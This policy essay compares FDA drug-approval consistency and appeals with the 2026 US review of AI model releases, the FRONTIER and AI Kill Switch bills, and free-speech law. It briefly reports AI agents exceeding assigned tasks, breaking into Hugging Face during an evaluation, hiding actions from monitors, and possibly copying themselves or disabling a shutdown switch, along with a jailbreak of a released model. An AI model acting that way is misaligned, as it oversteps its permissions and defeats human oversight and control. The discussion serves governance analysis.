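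The timing is fairly predictable too. According to GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), the FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. It allows two more months for an active ingredient that is new to the US market, and may add three if the company submits major new information during the review. The FDA's goal is to meet these deadlines 90 percent of the time, and GAO found that it did for applications from fiscal years 2014 to 2018. The deadlines cover only when the company should get an answer, and a drug doesn't go on sale by default if the FDA misses one.

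For difficult applications, the FDA may ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The vote is a useful clue to the FDA's decision but doesn't bind the agency. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports on a study of 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015, in which the FDA went against the committee's advice about one time in five. In 2026, the FDA approved an AstraZeneca breast cancer drug after a negative vote, according to RAPS's *Recon*.

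Guidance doesn't bind the FDA either. Its guidance documents state that they represent the agency's current thinking and give nobody any rights. This lets reviewers deal sensibly with an unusual drug, but it leaves a company that followed the guidance at risk if the agency's thinking changes.

### The trials behind 188 new drugs

In *Clinical trial evidence supporting FDA approval of novel therapeutic agents, 2005-2012*, Downing, Aminawung and colleagues (2014) collected the pivotal trials, those on which the FDA based its decision, for every new drug approved in those eight years. They found 448 trials for 188 drugs and 206 indications (approved uses).

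About 89 percent of the trials assigned patients at random, and about 80 percent were double-blind. But the FDA approved 37 percent of the indications on a single pivotal trial, and for 45 percent, every pivotal trial used a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure or tumor size that stands in for what patients care about.

Downing and colleagues also found that the trials differed with the field of medicine, the expected length of treatment, and whether the disease was rare. A sensible regulator would produce roughly this variation, even though it makes the standard look very flexible. A company can't run two large trials for a disease with a few hundred patients, and a trial of an antibiotic can be much shorter than one of a drug that people take for life.

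The study can't show whether the FDA treats similar drugs alike, because it compared the evidence for approved drugs without matching similar ones. For example, approving a lung cancer drug on one trial and a sleeping pill on two would add to the variation, even though both decisions could be correct. The study also left out rejected drugs.

### Fast and slow divisions

The FDA's drug reviewers work in divisions that specialize in groups of diseases. *An FDA Report Card* (DiMasi, Milne and Tabarrok, 2014) covers nearly 200 products that reached the market between 2004 and 2012. The fastest divisions, such as oncology, approved drugs nearly four times as quickly as the slowest, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

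GAO later examined 637 applications across 17 divisions, whose workloads differed widely. Priority applications made up 6 percent of the dermatology and dental division's workload and 56 percent of the anti-infective division's. After GAO controlled for target deadlines and other programs that speed up reviews, it found much less variation, with most divisions' average review times within two weeks of each other. RAPS noted that hematology and oncology were still two or three weeks faster.

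DiMasi and colleagues measured the time to approval, which can include several rounds of review, while GAO measured only the first round. Still, GAO's result is a good reason not to treat raw differences between decision-makers as evidence of unfairness. Neither study shows whether one division demands stronger evidence than another.

Reviewers' written disagreements give some indication of how much depends on the individual reviewer. According to TechTarget, a study of the files on new drugs the FDA approved found that 6.9 percent contained a dispute about whether to approve the drug at all. Only 18 of the 155 recorded disagreements of all kinds were between reviewers in the same discipline, such as two statisticians or two physicians. The study didn't cover drugs the FDA rejected, and reviewers may well have disagreed more about those.

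### Close calls

The clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from a study funded mainly by the FDA. Perrine Janiaud of Stanford and colleagues, some of them FDA statisticians, reviewed 912 applications and found 22 that the agency had first rejected over effectiveness and later approved. *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA's 'close call' approvals* (Schneider, 2021) describes what changed between the rejections and the approvals.

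In 15 cases, the FDA approved the drug after the company supplied new information, such as a new trial, corrected data or a new subgroup analysis. In the other seven, it approved the drug without any new information. Some decisions changed after a different division took over the application. In two cases, the company pointed out how the FDA had decided earlier applications, and this was the deciding factor in the approval.

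That last finding suggests that a company with good lawyers and knowledge of past decisions could do better than a rival with an equally good drug. None of the 22 decision memos cited the reasoning in an earlier approval. Each decision made sense on its own, but Janiaud and colleagues couldn't tell whether the FDA would have applied the same reasoning to the next drug. They recommended a searchable database of past decisions for the agency's staff.

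These 22 cases are about 2 percent of the applications, so they are weak evidence about ordinary ones. The study also didn't cover close calls that the FDA approved on the first attempt or those it never approved, and either group could contain more inconsistencies.

Regulators have good reason to treat two drugs differently when the disease, the available treatments or the strength of the data differ, but not when the reviewing division has changed or one company is better at finding precedents. Studies that count trials or days mostly capture the justified differences, and Janiaud and colleagues found the unjustified ones only by reading the files.

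### The FDA and its European counterpart

Another way to test a decision is to have someone else make it independently. This happens routinely with drugs, because companies usually want to sell them in Europe too. In a joint study, Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared what the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided about 107 new medicines between 2014 and 2016.

The two agencies agreed on whether to approve a medicine 91 percent of the time at first, and 98 percent of the time after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination, according to Paquet. In the end they disagreed about two drugs, both of which only Europe approved. According to EMA's summary, the most common reason for a difference was that the agencies drew different conclusions about effectiveness, followed by their having reviewed different data. Companies often applied in the United States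 first, so EMA sometimes had more trials or longer follow-up, and was then more likely to grant a standard approval or approve a broader use.

Agreement of 91 percent is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems if both agencies approve nearly every application. Two agencies that each approved 95 percent of applications at random would agree about 90 percent of the time. Regulators don't decide at random, and companies drop most bad drugs before applying. But when both agencies approve nearly all applications, they can disagree on only a few.

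Consistency is better tested on harder choices, such as which drugs are promising enough to get extra support at an earlier stage. The FDA and EMA each run a program that gives this support. Schneider (2022) reports in *Study* that the agencies gave the same answer to 93 (62 percent) of the 151 requests that companies made to both programs, granting 42 and denying 51. If the other 58 split evenly between the agencies, each granted about 47 percent of requests, and they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Most disagreements arose because the agencies read the same data differently or had different program policies.

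So two expert bodies with years of cooperation mostly agree about finished drugs, but on that assumption they agree only modestly better than chance about which early results look promising. They may also be diverging on rare diseases. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) describes a growing gap between the drugs that the two systems approve for rare diseases.

### Rejections and appeals

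When the FDA decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends a complete response letter that lists the problems. The company can fix them and resubmit. The FDA aims to review a resubmission within two months if the changes are small and six months if they are substantial. A company that thinks the FDA misjudged the evidence can instead request formal dispute resolution.

A company can appeal an FDA decision to the official above the one who made it, and then as far up as the commissioner. Golden (2020) explains in *Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration* that the company may use only the information behind the original decision. Even a new analysis of old data counts as new information and has to go back to the original reviewers as a resubmission, so an appeal tests only the original judgment. A provider that asks the European Commission to reassess its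 AI model must bring new reasons, so it has only the equivalent of a resubmission.

The FDA aims to answer an appeal within 30 days at each level below the commissioner, who has no time limit. The 30 days start again after a meeting or a request for clarification. Between 2003 and 2014, appeals within the agency's drug center took much longer if they went beyond one level.

| Levels of review | Share of disputes | Median response time | Mean response time |
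|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 30 days | 57 days |
| Two | 16% | 211 days | 249 days |
| Three | 5% | 256 days | 265 days |

The drug center granted 23 of the 140 appeals it reviewed, or 16 percent. Of the 29 appeals taken to a higher level, only one completely overturned the earlier decision.

Torrente and Kaur (2018), in *Formal Dispute Resolution*, argue from their experience as lawyers that many officially denied appeals are partial victories for the company, because the senior official offers an easier path to approval than the original reviewers did. They make their living from such appeals, but the argument is plausible, since a senior official who rejects an appeal but asks for one small trial instead of two large ones still saves the company years.

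A company can also go to court, where its prospects are much better than an exporter's because ordinary administrative law applies to the FDA. In *Bracco Diagnostics v. Shalala* (1997), a federal court temporarily stopped the FDA from regulating one company's ultrasound contrast agent as a medical device while holding similar products to the stricter requirements for drugs. The judge ruled that the FDA had to treat similar products alike, and didn't need to decide which category was right.

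### Eteplirsen: a senior official overrules the reviewers

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal genetic disease in which boys lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. In 2016 the FDA considered eteplirsen, a Sarepta Therapeutics drug meant to help about 13 percent of patients produce a shortened form of the protein. The main study had 12 boys. After the first 24 weeks all of them took the drug, so Sarepta compared their walking distances with those in other patients' records.

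The agency's reviewers were not convinced. In April an advisory committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the study did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. The committee also voted narrowly against accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit.

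The FDA asked for more muscle samples from another trial of eteplirsen. In 12 patients, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16 percent of the normal level to 0.44 percent after 48 weeks. Nobody disputed that the amount was very small. Janet Woodcock, who headed the drug center, thought the increase was reasonably likely to help patients. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, thought it was not, and appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf. An internal board sided with Unger on the science, but Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug in September.

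Both officials applied the same legal phrase to data from the same 12 patients. The law doesn't specify how much dystrophin is enough, and no earlier trial had established it. A different head of the drug center could easily have refused the drug, and European regulators refused it two years later.

The board also recorded Woodcock's concern that without an approval, Sarepta would run out of money to study eteplirsen and similar drugs. That worry is understandable when patients have no alternative, but it concerns the company's finances rather than whether the drug works, so it could not have helped a rich company with the same data.

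In January of the same year, the FDA had rejected drisapersen, another company's drug that worked in a similar way and was meant for the same patients. Drisapersen had been tested in larger, placebo-controlled trials, though the largest had failed. It also had serious side effects, including kidney damage and dangerously low platelet counts, while eteplirsen appeared quite safe. The different outcomes are therefore defensible, but a company looking only at the two drugs' evidence of effectiveness would have had trouble predicting which one the FDA would approve.

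The eteplirsen decision then helped Sarepta with its next drug. In August 2019 the FDA rejected golodirsen, a closely related drug for a different group of patients, citing infections at the infusion site and possible kidney damage. Sarepta appealed, the head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs sided with the company, and the agency approved the drug in December. At its best, an appeal can correct one office's decision within four months without requiring another trial.

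The FDA published the memos from the eteplirsen dispute, so outsiders can follow the argument in unusual detail, but they can't derive a rule from it. The agency's drug center has since tried to settle such disagreements more systematically. An FDA procedure describes how staff should document their differences and seek "alignment", which means supporting a decision without necessarily agreeing with it.

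### Moderna's flu vaccine: refused, then accepted

On February 3, 2026, the FDA refused to begin reviewing Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. Moderna had tested it in about 40,000 people aged 50 and over and found that it prevented more illness than a standard flu shot. In the refusal letter, Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine center, objected to the use of a standard shot as the comparison. American health authorities recommend stronger flu vaccines for people over 65.

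Moderna published the letter a week later and cited written advice from 2024, in which the same center had called a standard-dose comparison acceptable. The advice had also recommended one of the stronger vaccines for participants over 65, so the company had a warning. But the FDA had not required this, and it had raised no objection that would have stopped the trial.

On February 18, after a meeting, Moderna announced that the FDA would review the vaccine after all. The company hadn't run a new trial in those two weeks, but it had changed its request. It now asked for ordinary approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for older people, with another study of the older group to follow. *Amenable FDA review bodes well for Moderna's mRNA flu shot* (Kansteiner, 2026) reported in June that the FDA's papers for its advisory committee were favorable. The agency approved the vaccine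 on August 5 (ABC News, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine*, 2026) for people aged 50 and older (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna*, 2026).

The objection to the comparison was scientifically reasonable, because an older patient wants to know whether the new vaccine is better than the one a doctor would otherwise recommend. But the objection was a poor reason to refuse a review, since reviewers could have weighed it during the review, as they eventually did. The refusal also came after Moderna had finished a very large trial, when it could no longer change the design.

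Critics suspected that the administration's hostility to mRNA vaccines had played a part. Such influence is hard to establish from outside, and RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* reports that measuring it is complex. The quick reversal doesn't show whether the critics were right, since officials might have backed down because of the publicity, Moderna's new proposal, or both.

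A company with less money or a less famous product might have given up or spent years on another trial. Moderna could fight in public because it had the FDA's earlier advice in writing, while Anthropic had no comparable written advice when Commerce withdrew Fable 5.

### Publishing the rejection letters

Until 2025, the FDA generally kept its complete response letters secret if it never approved the drug. Companies described rejections in their own words and usually left a lot out. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases matched only 14 percent of the statements in the letters.

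In July 2025 the agency put more than 200 letters online, mostly for drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 for other applications and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them, with trade secrets removed.

This should help companies avoid other companies' mistakes. A developer can now read that the FDA rejected a rival's endpoint or found problems at a contract factory, and change its own plans before spending anything. Investors also learn the actual reasons for a rejection. Researchers can compare approved drugs with rejected ones, which Janiaud's team couldn't do for drugs that the FDA never approved.

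The letters are less useful for predicting close calls. They list what was wrong with one application, but reviewers don't have to say in them how much more evidence would have been enough or why a similar drug passed. The letters also serve as precedent only if reviewers have to consult them and explain any departures.

The Moderna refusal came about seven months after the FDA published its first batch of rejection letters. Openness didn't prevent an unexpected decision, but it seems to have made this one harder to sustain, because Moderna published the correspondence and anyone could compare the refusal with the earlier advice. The FDA's archive of rejection letters contributed little to this effect.

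### From two trials to one

In February 2026, Prasad and then-FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced in a medical journal that one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for new products. The FDA issued revised draft guidance on June 24 and took comments until September 22, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

The change was smaller than it sounded. More than a third of the indications that Downing and colleagues studied had relied on a single pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the most common number of studies behind an approval had already fallen to one in 2017. A company that believed the FDA firmly required two trials was therefore wrong about many drugs. The announcement brought the official position closer to what reviewers were doing,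 which makes decisions easier to foresee, at least for companies without an experienced regulatory department.

On the other hand, judging how good one trial is can be harder than checking that there are two. Under the draft, a single trial without strong outside support should be "highly persuasive", which typically involves features such as a meaningful endpoint, enough patients, little missing data and consistent results across subgroups. The draft doesn't specify how far strength in some of these can make up for weakness in another. The FDA may be more flexible still for serious or rare diseases, but it writes that there is "no single definition" of a flexible approach. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, sensibly concludes that companies should agree on their evidence with the FDA early.

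The second trial also helped screen out useless drugs. At the usual level of statistical significance, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Suppose that only a tenth of the drugs for a poorly understood disease work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. About one in five of the drugs that pass one trial would be useless, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those that pass two. The draft acknowledges the problem and suggests that the usual significance level may not be strict enough for such diseases, but a company then needs to know what level its reviewers will want.

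European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are exceptionally compelling. In September, EMA's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". A company planning to sell in both markets may still run two trials.

By December both officials who had announced the policy had left their posts, and the guidance was still a draft. A trial that starts now may not produce results for several years, so its sponsor must guess whether the next commissioner will keep the default. A rule change can make the next decision more predictable, but it can also make later decisions less predictable if companies come to expect another change.

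### What carries over to AI models

The FDA's procedures apply to AI models better than its evidence does. Reviewers and a developer could agree on the test conditions in advance, as the FDA and drug companies do with trial designs. They could then debate what the result means without first arguing over whether the test was fair.

Separating appeals from resubmissions would also have clarified the Fable 5 dispute. On appeal, a second official could have decided from the existing file whether Amazon's report revealed a serious danger. Anthropic could have used a resubmission to present new evidence on whether its new filter fixed the problem. Instead, in June 2026 the company had to negotiate both questions at once with the officials who had ordered the shutdown.

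The evidence is a much bigger obstacle. Researchers testing a heart drug can count heart attacks. Waiting to count the cyberattacks or epidemics that a released model causes would be unacceptable, so testers rely on benchmarks and exercises, which are surrogate endpoints. Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate because decades of trials have linked it to strokes, but no hacking benchmark has a comparable record. Eteplirsen is probably the better comparison, because experts could measure the protein but had no agreed way to tell whether the amount mattered.

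Drugs also stay the same after approval, since pharmacies sell the molecule that was tested in the trial and a company needs permission for important changes. Anthropic, by contrast, retrained one of Fable 5's filters during the 18 days of the export controls and changed its biology safeguards again in August. An approval that covered only the tested version would soon have been out of date, and extending it to every later version would have meant relying on tests of an earlier one.

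The law treats an unproven drug as unfit for sale, so when the evidence is inconclusive, the company has to do more work. No US law sets such a default for AI models. Officials who wanted one would have to decide what developers must prove, and it is much harder to test whether a model will not help anyone do serious harm than whether a drug lowers the risk of a stroke.

The FDA also has more time than AI reviewers do. Its standard target for reviewing a drug with a new active ingredient is a year, and the trials before that often take several years. An AI model may no longer be its developer's best after that long. FDA appeals that reached a second level took a median of 211 days, about as long as the time between the announcements of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5.2. A single review by one senior official within 30 days would be fast enough to be useful, and most FDA appeals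 end after a single review.

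## Proposals for making release decisions consistent

In the summer of 2026, the US government reviewed AI models informally, without published criteria or defined timelines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* (2026). Reformers want to replace some of the government's discretion with independent auditors, published criteria or court review. One way to compare their plans is by what each would have changed for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that June.

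### The case for discretion

Dangerous abilities can appear before anyone has written a rule for them. Anthropic's policies probably didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview in April, but restricting the model was sensible. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model went beyond its assigned tasks, a problem that a threshold for hacking ability would have missed.

Published thresholds also become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performed better when it reasoned for longer before answering. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, though it almost certainly took fewer than the 10^26 training operations at which a California bill of that year would have applied. A company can also plan its training to finish just under a compute threshold,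 especially if the law leaves open whether failed runs count. Thresholds based on dangerous abilities give developers a reason not to look for those abilities if finding one triggers new duties.

Officials may also have to act on intelligence that they can't publish, for example about attacks that a hostile government is preparing.

These are good reasons to keep a discretionary power in reserve for surprises, but they don't justify deciding every release case by case. Neither June case was much of a surprise. Anthropic had warned at launch that jailbreaks might be unavoidable, and OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. Companies that know the right people, or have learned how to talk to them, can also game a discretionary system.

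### Certifying the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that because thresholds are weak, the law should regulate large developers as companies. For example, the rules could apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI developers to banks because a failure in a bank's own processes can make its products risky overnight, which isn't true of a drug that has already left the factory.

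Dean Ball, who worked in the White House after writing that paper, turned the idea into a plan in *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in late June 2026. The government would license private auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and how it uses unreleased models internally. Certification could be compulsory, or it could bring benefits such as government contracts or protection from some lawsuits. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which would be among the companies audited.

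Under Ball's plan, Anthropic and OpenAI could have launched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on the dates they chose, without separate clearance for each model, as long as they kept their certificates. After Amazon reported its jailbreak, an auditor who already knew Fable 5's safeguards could have judged how serious it was, probably faster than officials who were new to the subject. But the plan leaves the national security agencies free to work on other threats, and it would not by itself have stopped Commerce from using export controls.

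Ball himself raises the main objection, that the auditors would only hold developers to their own promises. If Aster restricts models that solve 50 hacking tasks and Birch restricts models that solve 80, both can pass their audits. Ball replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that auditors who see inside several companies would gradually learn what works. His reply is plausible, but it means the plan would make decisions predictable years before it made them consistent.

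Companies might also pick lenient auditors, a problem that a single public tester would avoid. OpenAI's policy proposal called for a stronger CAISI as the government's main evaluator of leading models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Ball doubts that an agency could pay enough or buy computing power quickly enough. He also notes that senior officials fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, which is a fair reason to worry about a tester that depends on one administration.

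### Outside assessors and criteria for trusted partners

Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes keeping Executive Order 14409 but changing two parts of it. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the hacking threshold and decides which models cross it, though IAPS reads the order as giving several agencies a part in setting the threshold. Liu wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to act as outside assessors, with cleared officials still making the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions organizations perform.

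The published criteria would have helped most with GPT-5.6. A security company left out of the first 20 or so customers could have seen which criteria it did not meet, and officials would have had to explain why about 100 organizations could use Mythos 5 that same day. OpenAI could not have learned from the criteria when it could sell the model to everyone else.

The assessors could have done little in the Fable 5 case under the order as written, because the benchmark was unfinished and the dispute was about safeguards. With a broader mandate, a research center could have repeated Amazon's jailbreak and then given the same tasks to GPT-5.5. Anthropic had to run that comparison itself, which made the result less convincing.

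An extra assessor takes time and money. Liu replies that these centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. She adds that limits on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. But they depend on the Pentagon's money, and the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic. When a sponsor is in a dispute with a developer, an assessment would be more convincing if it came from a center with a different sponsor, or from two centers working separately.

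### A temporary power to restrict models

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a model quickly. It thinks Congress may have to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. These checks would apply whatever legal authority the government used, and would also cover open models.

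Anthropic would have benefited considerably, because Commerce would have had to disclose its action against Fable 5 and the company could have challenged that action in court. OpenAI would have gained less, because it agreed to the government's request and a court can't easily review a restriction that the company has accepted.

One objection is that the think tank accuses this administration of punishing its enemies, yet wants Congress to give the same administration an explicit power over AI models. The think tank answers that the administration has already taken that power, without limits. This answer is good only if the new limits replace the old authorities, so that officials cannot choose between them.

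The congressional override is weaker than it appears because, since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. If a restriction instead expired unless Congress extended it, the president would have to persuade Congress to keep it.

### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would write emergency powers of this kind into law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, also includes a version of Ball's plan, requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor and get a report at least every six months. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down.

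| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 training operations | Systems developed with over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| Trigger for an order | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA |
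| Advance notice | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent | None required |
| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding | No limit |
| Review by the department | Developer applies within 10 days; hearing and decision within 30 days of the application | Developer petitions within 48 hours; answer within five days, and silence means denial |
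| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, if the developer files within 60 days |
| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster on the scale used in California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The disaster must involve help with a weapon that is "not publicly available", a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". This arguably covers even a small but real chance of a disaster next year, because the risk is already present.

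The Kill Switch Act sets a lower bar for harm, at ten deaths or $100 million in damage from conduct that nobody intended. Some incidents count even without harm, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system. Incidents during structured testing don't count, which could matter a great deal because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue about whether a test still counts as structured testing once the model has left that environment.

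Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both date from July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act and the official House record of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. Kelley (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September, with new language on containment after the Hugging Face incident (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Saxena (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

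### What the bills would have changed in June

The FRONTIER Act might not have covered Fable 5. If it was one of the 2026 Anthropic models that Kaplan placed under 10^26 operations, Commerce could not have used the emergency power, but the bill would not have stopped Commerce from using export controls instead. The bill lets officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

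If Fable 5 was above the threshold, Anthropic would have been much better off. Lutnick would have had to explain why Anthropic could not be given a chance to fix the jailbreak first, and to state what would end the order. He could also have restricted only certain uses, or only versions without a particular safeguard, in which case Anthropic would not have had to switch the model off for everyone.

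At the hearing, Lutnick would have had to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Anthropic's best argument would have been that other public models gave the same help, so it was publicly available. Lutnick could have replied that a separate exception, for information anyone can find, covers only information available from sources other than general-purpose AI models. The hearing would at least have addressed how much the jailbreak added to what attackers already had, which was the question that mattered.

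The proposed timetable is less impressive. If Lutnick had issued a provisional order on June 12, it could have lasted 45 days, until July 27, without ordinary court review, whereas the real controls ended after 18 days. Anthropic's fastest remedy would have been to ask Lutnick to rescind the order, and he would have had to answer within 14 days.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's emergency power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a covered model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this limit applies only when officials act for that reason. A future secretary could instead cite diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick's June letter did, and argue that the bill doesn't apply.

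The bill would mainly have affected the negotiations over GPT-5.6. If it covered the model, OpenAI could have asked officials what imminent catastrophe they had found, and "Mythos-like" ability alone would have been a weak answer. OpenAI might still have agreed to a limited preview to stay on good terms with the government. The bill lets a developer sue over unauthorized restrictions, but a company that has chosen to cooperate is unlikely to sue.

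The Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorized action in either case. A person who tricks Fable 5 into writing an exploit is misusing it, which is different from the model pursuing a goal of its own, and GPT-5.6 had not been released. The act has no clause making it the only way for the government to act, so Commerce could still have sent Anthropic the same letter.

*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the FRONTIER Act would give the government a lot of information but let it act only on large events. For example, developers would have to report a loss of control that harmed nobody, but an emergency order would require a much greater danger. The high threshold is deliberate, though, and the auditors could recommend corrections for smaller problems. A lower threshold would also make it easier to order a shutdown over a narrow jailbreak.

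Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says the Kill Switch Act could be hard to carry out because a clever model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. The requirement looks practical for a model that stays on its developer's servers, since Anthropic cut off all users of two models within about five hours of Lutnick's letter. The objection is much stronger for a model that has already escaped, the case that most worries the bill's supporters.

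### Licensing and free speech

American courts distrust any system in which people need official permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had shown a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors. The Court held that a censor must either grant a license or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove that the law doesn't protect the film. The court hearing the case must then decide promptly.

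Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the justices rejected a Chicago procedure that allowed 50 to 57 days before a case reached a judge. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day period is only a little shorter. Before the 45 days are up, a developer could challenge the emergency power itself as unconstitutional, but the exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order violates free speech.

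*Freedman* may not apply, however, because courts haven't settled whether an AI model is speech. Hardly anyone reads a model's weights, which are arguably closer to a machine part than to a film. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated code as speech but let the government regulate what the code does under a less demanding test. That approach would suit a restriction aimed at hacking ability, though weights, unlike source code, are not something people write and read.

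The weights question mostly concerns open models. Fable 5's users never received its weights, so a challenge to the June order would have depended on whether the model's answers are speech and whether users have a right to receive them. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Even if courts treated model releases as speech, they might not require every *Freedman* safeguard for a rule that applies regardless of a speaker's message. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large park events that lacked those safeguards. It still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. The June restrictions would have had trouble meeting even that requirement, since nobody had published a standard for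 either model.

Calling GPT-5.6's restriction a request would not necessarily have protected it in court either. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices about objectionable titles and described them as advice. The Supreme Court treated the notices as censorship because of the pressure behind them. To rely on this precedent, OpenAI would have had to persuade a court that a model deserves the same protection as a book and that the company had given in to a threat.

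### What an appeal could examine if the threshold is secret

An appeal is harder when the threshold is classified, but it can still be worthwhile. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to give up wind farms near a Navy site. A federal appeals court ruled that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before taking its property. A developer could ask for at least the same access and chance to respond, and a reviewer with a security clearance could examine the classified evidence.

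Suppose Aster's model solves 62 of 100 tasks on the government's hacking test, and the secret threshold is 60. Without revealing the threshold, the reviewer could check several things:

- whether officials tested the version that Aster planned to sell, with the number of attempts and the tools that their own procedure required;
- whether the score was far enough above the threshold to rule out chance, which 62 is not, so the reviewer could order a second test with new tasks;
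- whether a rival with a similar score and similar safeguards got a different decision;
- whether a narrower restriction, such as blocking one kind of request, would have been enough.

Aster probably couldn't raise the third point itself, because Birch's results are confidential, so the reviewer would have to check the earlier files without being asked. This would take little time, since there are only a few leading models a year, and it would improve consistency more than any argument Aster's lawyers could make.

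The reviewer would be poorly placed to decide whether 60 was the right threshold, because that depends on intelligence about attackers and on how much risk the country should accept. Judges usually defer to officials on both. But officials could give the reviewer a sealed copy of the threshold before testing a model. The reviewer could then confirm that officials hadn't changed the threshold after seeing whose model was close to it.

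The FRONTIER Act doesn't fully solve the secrecy problem. For the hearing, the secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order, with no exception for classified material. A secretary might therefore avoid relying on the classified benchmark, even where it is the best evidence. The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has published relevant methods, which gives the secretary a reason not to publish any.

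The secretary can also pick the hearing officer, so the hearing has the same weakness as an export appeal. A small panel outside Commerce and the NSA would be more independent, and its members could already hold clearances when a case arrived. It would have to work quickly because developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, as Ball points out in his Hyperdimensional essay. If that period is four months, a 30-day appeal uses up a quarter of it. For a suspected jailbreak, the panel could decide within days whether to keep the model offline while it considers the rest of the case.

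An appeal also needs a decision to review. Anthropic had a letter it could have contested, but OpenAI had only a request, some conversations and a customer list. A law could require officials to put any request to delay or limit a release in writing, with reasons, and could let the developer appeal it like an order. OpenAI might not have used that right in June, but the next developer could have read the request and the reasons for it.
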